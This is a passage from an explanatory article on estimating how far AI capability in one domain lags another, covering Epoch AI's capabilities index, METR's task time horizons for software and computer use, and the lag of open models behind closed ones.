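A model can therefore score quite differently on two benchmarks with the same difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

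An analyst who compared raw percentages would find that WeirdML lags ARC-AGI at one score and leads it at another, although the index rates the two benchmarks as equally difficult. By the formula, a score of 72% requires an ECI of about 150 on ARC-AGI and 157 on WeirdML. Epoch AI found that the best models' ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, AI would reach 72% on WeirdML six months later than on ARC-AGI, but would reach 25% seven months earlier.

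Epoch AI fits the index by finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the benchmark scores. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. The version in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. It did not use release dates or training compute. In November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best estimate.

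The scores do not determine where the scale starts or how large a point is. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty does not change the expected scores. Neither does multiplying them all by a constant, if the slopes are divided by the same constant. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A different convention would rescale all models in the same way, so it would not affect the lag between any two groups of models.

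The index cannot measure lags between domains, because its formula gives each model only one capability. Suppose that every AI system is much worse at operating a computer than at mathematics. The formula has no separate term for a model's ability at computer use, so the fit can only give the computer-use benchmarks a higher difficulty. It would do the same if AI were equally good in both domains and the computer-use tests happened to contain harder tasks. The index cannot distinguish these two cases, and a domain lag is supposed to measure the difference between them. As Epoch AI notes, difficulty on this scale means difficulty for the average AI model, not for people.

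One number describes most models well. In the Rosetta Stone paper, the formula's predictions explained on average 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for variation that one number misses. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for as much of the variation between models as possible. A general component, on which every benchmark counts positively, captured about half the variation. The next component was barely distinguishable from noise. It gave positive weight to OSWorld and OSUniverse, which test computer use, and negative weight to video understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it and GPT-5 lowest.

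Some models are better suited to computer use and others to hard mathematics. But this kind of analysis detects only differences between models, so a two-year lag in computer use that all of them shared would not appear in any component.

Epoch AI's post also discusses why scores rise together. One underlying ability may improve them all, or developers may work on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. If developers have to improve each ability separately, a lag between domains partly reflects where they have spent their money, and it could change quickly when they spend it elsewhere.

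### Separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity

Epoch AI's domain-specific indices give each model a separate capability score for each domain. For mathematics and software, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that domain alone. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in a domain to receive a value. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so for that domain Epoch AI first adds 34 and refits the whole index.

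An analyst can't read the lag off a plot of the best mathematics index and the best software index over time, because the benchmark difficulties used to calculate both come from the general index. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model has a general ECI of 130 in one year and 150 in a later year. The first model solves half of an easy mathematics benchmark and half of an easy software benchmark. The second solves half of a harder benchmark in each domain. The general fit puts both easy benchmarks at a difficulty of about 130 and both harder ones at about 150, so the best models' mathematics and software indices each rise from 130 to 150.

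That result would be the same if the harder mathematics benchmark contained research problems and the harder software benchmark contained exercises only slightly longer than the easy ones. The difficulties in each domain adjust until the best models' progress matches the general pace, so the lag between the two frontier curves would be close to zero by construction. This is why Epoch AI warns against using the indices for long-run comparisons.

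The indices can still show sudden jumps in one domain and changes in a model family's relative strengths. Epoch AI found that Claude had been relatively strong in software through most generations, and that its relative weakness in mathematics may have been fading by May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had mathematics scores within one point of their general index scores.

At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, one point corresponds to about a month of progress. A Claude model whose mathematics score is one point below its general score is therefore about a month behind other models of the same general level in that subject. It may still be far better at mathematics than at software, if AI models in general are.

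A measure of difficulty that does not depend on models' scores would avoid this circularity. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a method that rates individual tasks on 18 types of demand. Two tasks from different domains could then count as equally hard based on their content. But someone still has to decide that a high demand for one ability equals a high demand for another, which is again the problem of finding equal levels across domains.

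### Four skills and nine groups of people

In August 2026, researchers combined fitted difficulty with human reference groups by including nine groups of people among the test-takers, alongside AI models. The groups range from average humans to committees of experts in a field, and include two groups of high-school students. The researchers also replaced the single capability in the ECI formula with four skills for each test-taker, because one capability could not fit both people and models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite.

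Each benchmark in this version has a weight for each skill. The expected score depends on whether the weighted sum of a test-taker's skills exceeds the benchmark's difficulty, so a strong skill can make up for a weak one. The researchers also set a minimum score for each benchmark to allow for guessing.

The data covered only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, about six scores per test-taker. With so few scores, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of skills, so the researchers added two assumptions. The first was that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and committees at least as good as their members. The second was that each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, would probably improve on the one before, though the data could override this. With both assumptions, repeated runs produced the same four skills, and the fit predicted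 left-out scores much better than a version with a single capability.

The researchers named the skills after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- Fluid intelligence covers abstract puzzles. The best models were at about the level of a skilled generalist. The researchers expected them to reach domain experts by spring 2027 and the top human performers by mid-2028.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning covers tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models had probably passed every human group.
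- Agentic capabilities covers long tasks, including software projects. The best models were just reaching the skilled generalist, and the researchers expected them to pass committees of experts by mid-2027.
- Legacy question answering covers older tests that developers no longer run on their best models, so the researchers made no forecast for it.

The human groups are the only performance levels that the four skills share, so we can use them to calculate how far one skill lags another. The researchers report that every model since 2023 is above the human groups in scientific knowledge. If AI reaches the domain expert level in fluid intelligence in spring 2027, that skill will have trailed scientific knowledge by more than three years at that level. The best models reached the skilled generalist level in agentic capabilities and fluid intelligence at about the same time, so there is no clear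 lag between those two skills at that level.

These lags depend heavily on what the tests of human experts measured. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, domain experts scored 81% and the best models scored 95%. On a test of hazardous chemistry knowledge, experts scored 43% and the best models scored 81%. The researchers suspect that the models lead in science more because their recall is broad than because they can do research. For long agentic tasks, the human levels come from only a handful of measurements.

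The fit also has a second solution that describes the scores equally well. Six of the ten runs produced the results above, and the other four placed the human groups on average 2.7 units lower in agentic capabilities and 0.7 units higher in fluid intelligence. In this second solution, AI is close to passing every human group on agentic tasks but still below the average human on abstract puzzles. The estimates for the frontier models are the same in both solutions, but the two skills are level in the first and far apart in the second. Even within the majority solution, the 95% ranges for the forecasts span several more years.

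### The same test in several languages

A shared level of performance is most plausible when the two domains are languages and one test is a translation of the other. A chemistry question requires the same knowledge in Swahili as in English, and the same model can answer both versions.

OpenAI compared languages in this way in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It machine-translated MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and university subjects, into 26 other languages. In 24 of them, GPT-4 scored higher than the previous generation, GPT-3.5, had in English. Among OpenAI's models, those 24 languages were therefore less than one generation behind English.

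Translation errors can still make a lag appear where none exists. Suppose the translation makes 4% of questions unintelligible, so a model has to guess among four options on those. A model that scores 94% in English would then score about 91% in translation, even if it understood both languages equally well. If the test is close to saturation and the best English score rises by only two points a year, that three-point gap would look like a lag of almost a year and a half.

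Translating a question can also change its difficulty. Fewer texts cover American law in Swahili than in English, so a model answering a question about it in Swahili has to draw on what it learned in English. It makes sense to count this added difficulty as part of the lag when the aim is to estimate how well AI serves Swahili speakers who study American law, but less sense when the aim is to measure the model's command of Swahili.

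The same approach can work wherever a task stays the same and only its form changes, such as when a model receives a mathematics problem as text or as a photograph. It cannot connect mathematics to computer use, because there is no way to translate a proof into a sequence of mouse clicks.

### Matching levels by their results in the world

Bond and Lang suggest giving school tests a meaningful scale by relating scores to something people care about, such as later earnings, and they discuss scales tied to adult outcomes in later work. For AI, this would mean calling two levels of performance equal when they have the same practical value. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, partly because customers' willingness to pay for a better model has an obvious unit.

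Measuring two domains in money does not guarantee that equal amounts reflect equal ability. If companies pay ten times as much for software as for translation, AI could earn more from mediocre programming than from excellent translation, and a measure based on revenue would rank its programming higher. Value also depends on how people use the models. Lewis points out that the length of software tasks that AI could complete grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while studies of programmers found effects on productivity from roughly −20% to +20%.

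### Does AI capability have a y-axis?

Lewis goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has meaningful distances. A good vertical axis would be an interval scale, like the Celsius scale, on which a one-degree difference means the same thing everywhere. Test scores are at best connected to capability in two loose steps, from the score to what the test measures and from that to the ability people care about. These connections are enough to preserve order, so a model with a higher score is probably better, but they do not preserve distances. For example, someone who answers six out of ten questions correctly on a mathematics test is not 50% better at mathematics than someone who answers four correctly.

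According to Lewis, the ECI does not solve this problem because its distances come from the choice of an S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a slope of one, the step from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and the step from 27% to 88% counts as three. Other curves would fit the scores about as well but give different distances. In one comparison Lewis cites from the Rosetta Stone paper, a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explained 86.8% of the variation, compared with 86.4% for the S-shaped curve.

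Lewis is more concerned about how benchmarks develop. Designers make new ones to separate the best models of the day. If AI progress slowed while new benchmarks covered ever narrower ranges of ability, scores could still suggest steady progress. The ECI can distinguish this from real progress only if every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching, which Lewis doubts. Benchmarks released from 2024 on have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones, which might explain part of the acceleration in the index that year. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the same pattern would appear if the acceleration were real.

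Epoch AI's *FAQ* takes the opposite view of its scale. It says that a rise from 100 to 110 ECI points should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and that a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress. It adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI scores.

This dispute matters little for lags measured on a single scale. The Rosetta Stone paper uses an exponential function to convert the index into the length of task that AI can complete. The index rises in a nearly straight line on a chart, while task length curves steeply upward. Lewis regards the two charts as essentially the same picture with a different axis. To the extent that the conversion holds, a group of models that trails another by seven months on one chart also trails it by seven months on the other.

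Dividing a small gap in points by the leader's monthly gain is also a fairly safe way to convert it into months. If a different scale stretched that range by half, the gap and the monthly gain would both grow by half, and the result would be the same. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes a similar point about ratios, which can cancel out units of unclear meaning. The method becomes unreliable when the gap is so wide that a different scale would stretch some parts of it more than others.

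But part of the argument does apply to lags, because the choice of tests can change even the order of models. The Y-axis post compares a model that solves about 40% of FrontierMath's ordinary problems and 20% of its hardest ones with a model that solves 60% and 5%. Neither is clearly better at mathematics. If the designers add enough of the hardest problems, the first model sets the record instead of the second, and every date that depends on that record may change. Lewis expects the same effect in a general index when new coding benchmarks favour models that are good at coding.

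A lag in years also does not measure the size of a capability gap. If domain B was two years behind A in 2022 and is two years behind today, the capability gap may be much larger or smaller now than it was then. The change depends on how much A improved in the two years before each date, which can only be measured on a scale with meaningful distances.

When measuring lags between domains, the lack of matching levels across domains is a more serious problem than the lack of equal distances within each one. Even if mathematics and computer use each had a perfect interval scale, an analyst would still have to decide which point on one corresponds to which point on the other. Early thermometers had a similar problem because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, but their makers could put both kinds in freezing and boiling water. Lewis observes that AI measurement has very few such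 external reference points.

The Y-axis post recommends recording the dates of specific milestones instead of interpreting slopes. Rescaling the Y-axis would not change the date when an AI first solved a certain class of research problem, or first completed a tax return online without help. But the number of years between two such milestones in different domains is a capability lag only if both represent the same level of performance, which can't be determined from the dates.

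## Lags in years from the length of tasks AI can complete

METR compares AI capability across domains by how long tasks take people. If a programming task and a computer-use task each take a skilled person two minutes, they count as equally demanding. A model's time horizon in a domain is the length of task it completes with 50% success. The lag between two domains is the number of years between AI reaching a given time horizon in one and reaching it in the other.

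### How METR fits a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method using software and research tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs 20 minutes and another needs 80, the geometric mean is √(20 × 80) = 40 minutes, while the ordinary average is 50. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals average about five years of relevant experience. But they don't know the project in advance, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer.

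Each model attempts every task several times. METR then fits a curve for the probability that the model succeeds on a task of length t:

p(t) = σ(β[log₂ h − log₂ t]),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), h is the model's horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β, or about 1.8 for a slope of 0.6. With that slope, a model whose horizon is 100 minutes should complete 65% of 50-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

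This method measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, whereas the ECI infers difficulty from AI models' scores. If every model is bad at operating a computer, they all get short time horizons in that domain, so the lag is visible.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the AI's own working time can differ. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model spent about 40 minutes per task on a computer-use benchmark whose median task takes people 1.6 hours. An AI with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

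### Nine benchmarks from other domains

METR extended the method to other domains in July 2025 without running new experiments. It chose nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and offered some way to estimate how long people take. Some of these are multiple-choice tests, so METR added the probability of guessing correctly, c, to the formula:

p(t) = c + (1 − c) · σ(β[log₂ h − log₂ t]).

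For four-option multiple choice, c is 0.25, and a model should score 62.5% on questions exactly as long as its horizon. For open answers, c is zero. Answers on the AIME mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so METR set c to 1/1000.

Where METR had scores for single tasks, or for groups of easy, medium and hard tasks, it chose the values of h and β that made the observed scores most probable. For several benchmarks it had only a total score, which isn't enough to determine both values. METR therefore assumed a slope β of 0.6, roughly the average on its own software tasks, and found the horizon h at which the predicted average score matched the actual one. As an invented example, suppose a benchmark has three tasks, of 1, 4 and 16 minutes, and a model averages 40%. The horizon is then 2.2 minutes, at which the formula predicts success rates of 67%, 38% and 15%, averaging 40%.

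METR also left a benchmark out of its main analysis if the slope was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. At a slope of 0.25, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, and METR considers this relationship too weak for a horizon to be meaningful.

### Results by domain

The study describes the best models as of about March 2025.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Time horizon | Doubling time |
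|---|---|---|---|
| Software and reasoning | METR's own tasks, LiveCodeBench, MATH, Mock AIME, GPQA Diamond | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla FSD | Minutes between driver interventions, times 0.69 | About 20 months |
| Video understanding | Video-MME, CG-Bench | None that METR considers meaningful | – |

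METR described computer use as "~2 years behind" the software and reasoning group. One possible cause was inaccurate mouse clicks, which OSWorld's developers had found in more than 75% of the 550 failures they examined. But models also did poorly on WebArena, where they can read a web page's structure as text, so METR doubted that clicking explained the whole lag.

For self-driving, METR used drivers' reports of how far a Tesla travels before a person has to take over, and converted distance to time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If interventions occur at a constant rate, the car has a 50% chance of driving without one for 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the average interval between them. An average interval of an hour therefore gives a horizon of about 42 minutes. This horizon doubled only 0.6 times a year. METR notes that Waymo, another self-driving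 car developer, is probably far ahead of Tesla but does not publish the necessary data.

Converting a ratio of horizons into a lag requires the leading domain's rate of progress, because domains progress at very different speeds. A domain with half the horizon of software is about four months behind at software's recent pace, while one with half the horizon of Tesla's cars is 20 months behind at theirs.

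### Where the two years come from

In development economics, a time lag is roughly the gap between leader and follower at a given time, multiplied by the leader's average time per unit of change. On a logarithmic scale of task length, the natural unit is a doubling. A 50-fold gap in task length between software and computer use is log₂(50) ≈ 5.6 doublings. If software took four months per doubling, computer use was about 23 months behind. At seven months per doubling, the lag would be more than 39 months.

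METR has published both doubling times, seven months as the average for software since 2019 and four months as the faster pace it saw from 2024. A backward-looking lag depends on the leader's pace while it covered the distance between the two horizons. The follower's pace doesn't affect this lag, though it would matter for a forecast of when computer use will catch up. Software models had a horizon of about 100 minutes in early 2025, so the relevant period is when their horizon grew from two minutes to 100. The seven-month average also includes earlier years, when the best models could handle only tasks of a few seconds.

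The four-month pace is the better choice, but it is an estimate for 2024 onwards, and the period we apply it to may have started earlier. We can check the result against the date when models reached a two-minute horizon in software. AI Directory, a website that summarises METR's results, puts the best models at about 30 seconds when ChatGPT came out in late 2022. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives four minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Software therefore passed two minutes between those dates, and computer use, at about two minutes in March 2025, was 24 to 28 months behind.

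A constant seven-month doubling time would place the match in late 2021, about a year before software models could complete even 30-second tasks. Going by the dated horizons, software took 24 to 28 months to cover the 5.6 doublings, or 4.3 to 5 months per doubling. The faster rate agrees with METR (2026), the January revision of the software measurements, which found a doubling time of 4.3 months since 2023 and 196 days, close to seven months, over the whole period.

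The dates also show that the two-year lag depends little on the exact ratio between the horizons. METR's post variously describes computer-use horizons as 40 to 100 times, about 50 times and about 100 times shorter than the others. At four months per doubling, a ratio of 40 gives a lag of 21 months and a ratio of 100 gives 27. But the software frontier rose from 30 seconds to four minutes within a few months, so it passed every horizon in that range during the same winter. Measured from a software horizon of 100 minutes, the ratio could be anywhere from 25 to 200 and the lag would still be roughly two years.

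### When longer tasks are not harder

The calculation depends on longer tasks being harder for AI. In video understanding, METR found that questions about longer videos are only slightly harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes, and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If this trend continued, its success rate would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

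To check whether the long videos just contained a lot of irrelevant footage, METR ran GPT-4o mini on CG-Bench, whose 3,000 questions come with the length of the segments needed to answer them. It again found little or no relationship between length and the model's accuracy. METR's explanation is that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. Video length is also a poor measure of human time, since people can skip through a video. METR therefore excluded video and recommended reporting the percentage score instead.

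Even in software, the time a task takes a human doesn't always predict whether an AI can do it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it, although price should roughly reflect an engineer's hours. METR still had no explanation in a January 2026 note on the limits of its method. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

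Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data on 228 software tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of the time humans take with a flexible curve. Human time predicts difficulty well over the full range, but the curve is nearly flat from two to 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for AI than a two-minute one. Improving from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than improving from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

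Stretching or squeezing a scale that both domains share doesn't change a backward-looking lag, but the flat region still makes dates hard to estimate precisely, because a tiny difference in ability can look like a large difference in horizon. Software models were in this region from March 2023 until some time in 2024. If a computer-use horizon falls between two and 30 minutes, the matching date could be off by many months. Computer-use tasks may also have their own flat regions, in different places.

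METR had only total scores for OSWorld, so it couldn't test whether longer tasks were harder. Task-level OSWorld data was among the first items on its list of future experiments.

### Guesswork in the human times

Many of the human times in the cross-domain study are rough. For MATH, a set of school competition problems, the lead author timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used eight, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard programming puzzles, roughly how long they had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. For the AIME, he spread the contest's 180 minutes over its 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest. METR's software tasks have better data, but Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of them use experts' estimates instead of measured times.

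METR argues that horizons span such a wide range that these errors hardly affect the trend. Its original tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, and adding random noise to the human times barely changed the results. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this independently and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable, since a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

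That defence works for growth within a domain. A lag between domains compares the horizons themselves, so an error in only one domain's horizons changes the lag. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months if horizons double every four months.

METR treats failed human attempts differently for computer use and software. People completed 72% of OSWorld tasks, so METR divided their times by 0.72 to allow for the failures. This lengthened the computer-use horizon by 38% and shortened the lag behind software by about two months. METR didn't adjust the times for its own software tasks, because people often failed those for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as lack of relevant expertise. Leaving those times unadjusted also makes computer use look closer to software, and METR acknowledges that it may make software horizons too short compared with those in other domains.

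### Horizons outside the range of the tasks

A horizon may also be much shorter or longer than any task in the benchmark, in which case its estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR warns that its method for total scores can produce large errors far from the median task length. Suppose every task on a computer-use test takes two minutes and a model completes 20% of them. With the assumed slope of 0.6, its horizon is 24 seconds, but it would be 46 seconds with a slope of 1 and five seconds with a slope of 0.3. The difference between 24 seconds and five is 2.3 doublings, or nine months of lag.

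METR checked the shortcut on its own software tasks, where it could also do the full calculation. The two results always agreed within a factor of two, and usually within 25%. On LiveCodeBench, however, the true slope is much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut gave OpenAI's high-scoring o4-mini far too long a horizon.

### Benchmarks and ordinary work

METR acknowledges that its sample favours domains where AI does well. Benchmarks have to be cheap to run and score, so they tend to use automatic scoring, which developers can also use to train their models. People may also prefer to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing from the study. OSWorld was the main source of evidence on domains with short horizons, so METR could not tell whether such domains usually catch up.

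Newer evidence suggests that the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work is large even within software and research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as those for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those for Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which is almost as large as the gap between computer use and software in 2025. However, Naam's METR-style horizons are extrapolated from ECI scores, so any error in that conversion also affects the ratios.

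For some work, nobody has found a way to calculate a horizon. METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These ratings show progress, but they can't be matched to a date in the history of software horizons.

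### Software horizons since 2025

The software time horizon has grown considerably since the cross-domain study. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. By late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached about 4 hours 49 minutes. In the limitations note, METR stresses that this figure is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The note's author still stands by the long-run growth rate and considers it more important than any single model's horizon.

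The same note repeats that computer-use horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than software horizons, and adds poor perception as a cause. It also gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. AI models had that horizon on software tasks about two and a half years before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in September 2025, but one household chore doesn't represent a whole domain.

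In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

### Computer use after the two-minute tasks

The original OSWorld's tasks are now too short to measure computer use's current lag. The median task takes people about two minutes, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which covers a corrected version of the test, lists Claude Fable 5 at 86% and the best agent system at 90%. If all tasks took two minutes and the slope were 0.6, a score of 86% would mean a horizon of 16 minutes. If 5% of the tasks were also faulty and impossible to complete, the same score would mean 27 minutes. Both domains have passed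 the two-minute level, so the lag there is settled at about two years.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It must follow a written guide, find receipts in email and bank records, react to a message that arrives midway, and ask the user about an inconsistency. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, compared with 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

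The new benchmark also provides the evidence on task length that METR lacked. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and the models shown completed none of the longer ones. If the short tasks average 30 minutes, this implies a slope of at least about 0.4, enough to pass METR's exclusion rule. But the time a task takes people is still an imperfect guide to how hard it is for agents, which often fail at tasks that people find easy.

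We can roughly update the lag by treating all 108 tasks as 1.6 hours long and keeping METR's slope of 0.6. Claude Opus 4.8's score then gives a horizon of about 20 minutes. The results on short tasks suggest a shorter horizon, perhaps seven minutes for the two slightly weaker models. If software horizons grew at a steady exponential rate from GPT-4's four minutes in March 2023 to o3's 92 minutes in April 2025, they reached seven minutes around August 2023 and 20 minutes around April 2024. Computer use was therefore two to three years behind software in June 2026. For software tasks this short, the time humans take barely predicts difficulty, so even this range may be too narrow.

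Later scores are much higher but harder to compare. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0*, a page that collects results, separates strict scores, which count only fully completed tasks, from partial scores, which give credit for each checkpoint reached. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 41.7% strict and 77.9% partial on an August 2026 version of the benchmark. Anthropic had modified some of the tasks and the grading for this run.

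By the same rough method, the strict score gives a horizon of about 65 minutes, which AI reached on software tasks in early 2025, so the lag would be a little over a year and a half. Treating the partial score as a success rate would give a horizon of almost seven hours and a lag of well under a year. The strict score is the right one to use because a time horizon refers to completed tasks. GPT-6 Astra's published score of 72.6% is a partial score on a subset of the tasks, so it can't be converted to a horizon this way.

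The longer tasks also test different skills from the short ones. In 2025 many failures came from clicking in the wrong place. On OSWorld 2.0, models rarely have trouble with basic screen control, but they lose track of instructions, miss new information, guess when they should ask, and fail to check their work. They also often bypass the screen. GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its effort to code, programming interfaces and direct file operations. Part of the recent progress in computer use may therefore be progress in software, the domain METR used as the baseline for measuring the lag.

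## Estimating a lag from benchmark records and its margin of error

Once two series of scores share a scale, estimating the lag between them requires little more than a list of models with their scores and release dates. Researchers have most often estimated the lag between open (downloadable) and closed models. Both groups are scored on the same tests, so their scores are already comparable, but the remaining problems, such as noisy scores and missing tests, also affect estimates of the lag between domains.

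### From a list of scores to a lag

The calculation has five steps:

1. Sort each group's models by release date and keep only those that beat every earlier model in the group. These form the frontier curve.
2. Choose a level of performance, often the follower's best score on a given day.
3. Find the date on which each group reached that level.
4. Subtract the leader's date from the follower's, or from the current date for a backward-looking lag.
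5. Repeat for other levels or other days, and average the results.

The third step needs a rule for scores that fall between two records. The table below lists some of the closed models that set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with Epoch AI's May 2026 scores for them.

| Release date | Closed model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 |
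| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.7 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |

The Chinese company Moonshot released the open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. Its score of 151.6 falls between those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so its lag depends on the date the analyst assigns to that level.

| Rule for dating a score of 151.6 | Matching date | Lag (months) |
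|---|---|---|
| Best closed model below it | 7 August 2025 | 8.4 |
| Straight line between the models on either side | 24 September 2025 | 6.8 |
| First closed model at or above it | 18 November 2025 | 5.0 |
| First closed model more than two points above it | 11 December 2025 | 4.3 |
| First closed model more than three points above it | 5 February 2026 | 2.4 |

Two public trackers use the third rule. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the gap as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. Of 324 open models, 23 beat every open model before them, and their lags ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months. yaroslavvb removed one apparent record-holder from early 2024 by hand, because the underlying index consists of hard modern tests on which early models score too low to rank reliably.

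The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that keeps a common scale over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag then grew by 29 days because no open model beat it in that time.

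The lag at release is therefore the low point of a cycle. Suppose, with invented numbers, that closed models improve steadily, and that every six months a new open model reaches the level closed models had four months earlier. The lag is four months at each release and grows to 10 months just before the next, so it averages seven months over all days. Averaging over levels instead of days also gives seven months, because each new open model passes a range of levels that closed models reached between 10 and four months earlier.

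Epoch AI has used both kinds of average. In October 2025, it averaged over levels and found that open models had been 3.5 months behind on average since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. For its four-month estimate in May 2026, it averaged the lag on each day from 1 January to 28 May. The increase from 3.5 to four months is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate.

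Chinese models lag American ones by seven months on average, twice the 3.5-month lag of open models behind closed ones, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. Part of the reason is probably that American companies made some of the best early open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Epoch AI also allowed Chinese models a one-point margin, which was stricter than the statistical test in its open–closed comparisons.

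### Dividing a score gap by yearly progress

Dividing the vertical gap by the leader's yearly progress is quicker than reading dates off the curve. The two methods agree if the yearly progress used is the leader's average pace between the lagging domain's current score and its own. In the invented series for domains A and B, the vertical gap in January 2026 was 18 points and the lag was three years. Domain A had gained only three points in the last year, and dividing by that pace gives a lag of six years. Dividing by its average pace since January 2023, six points a year, gives the correct three years. But calculating that average requires knowing when domain A reached domain B's current score, and that date already gives the lag.

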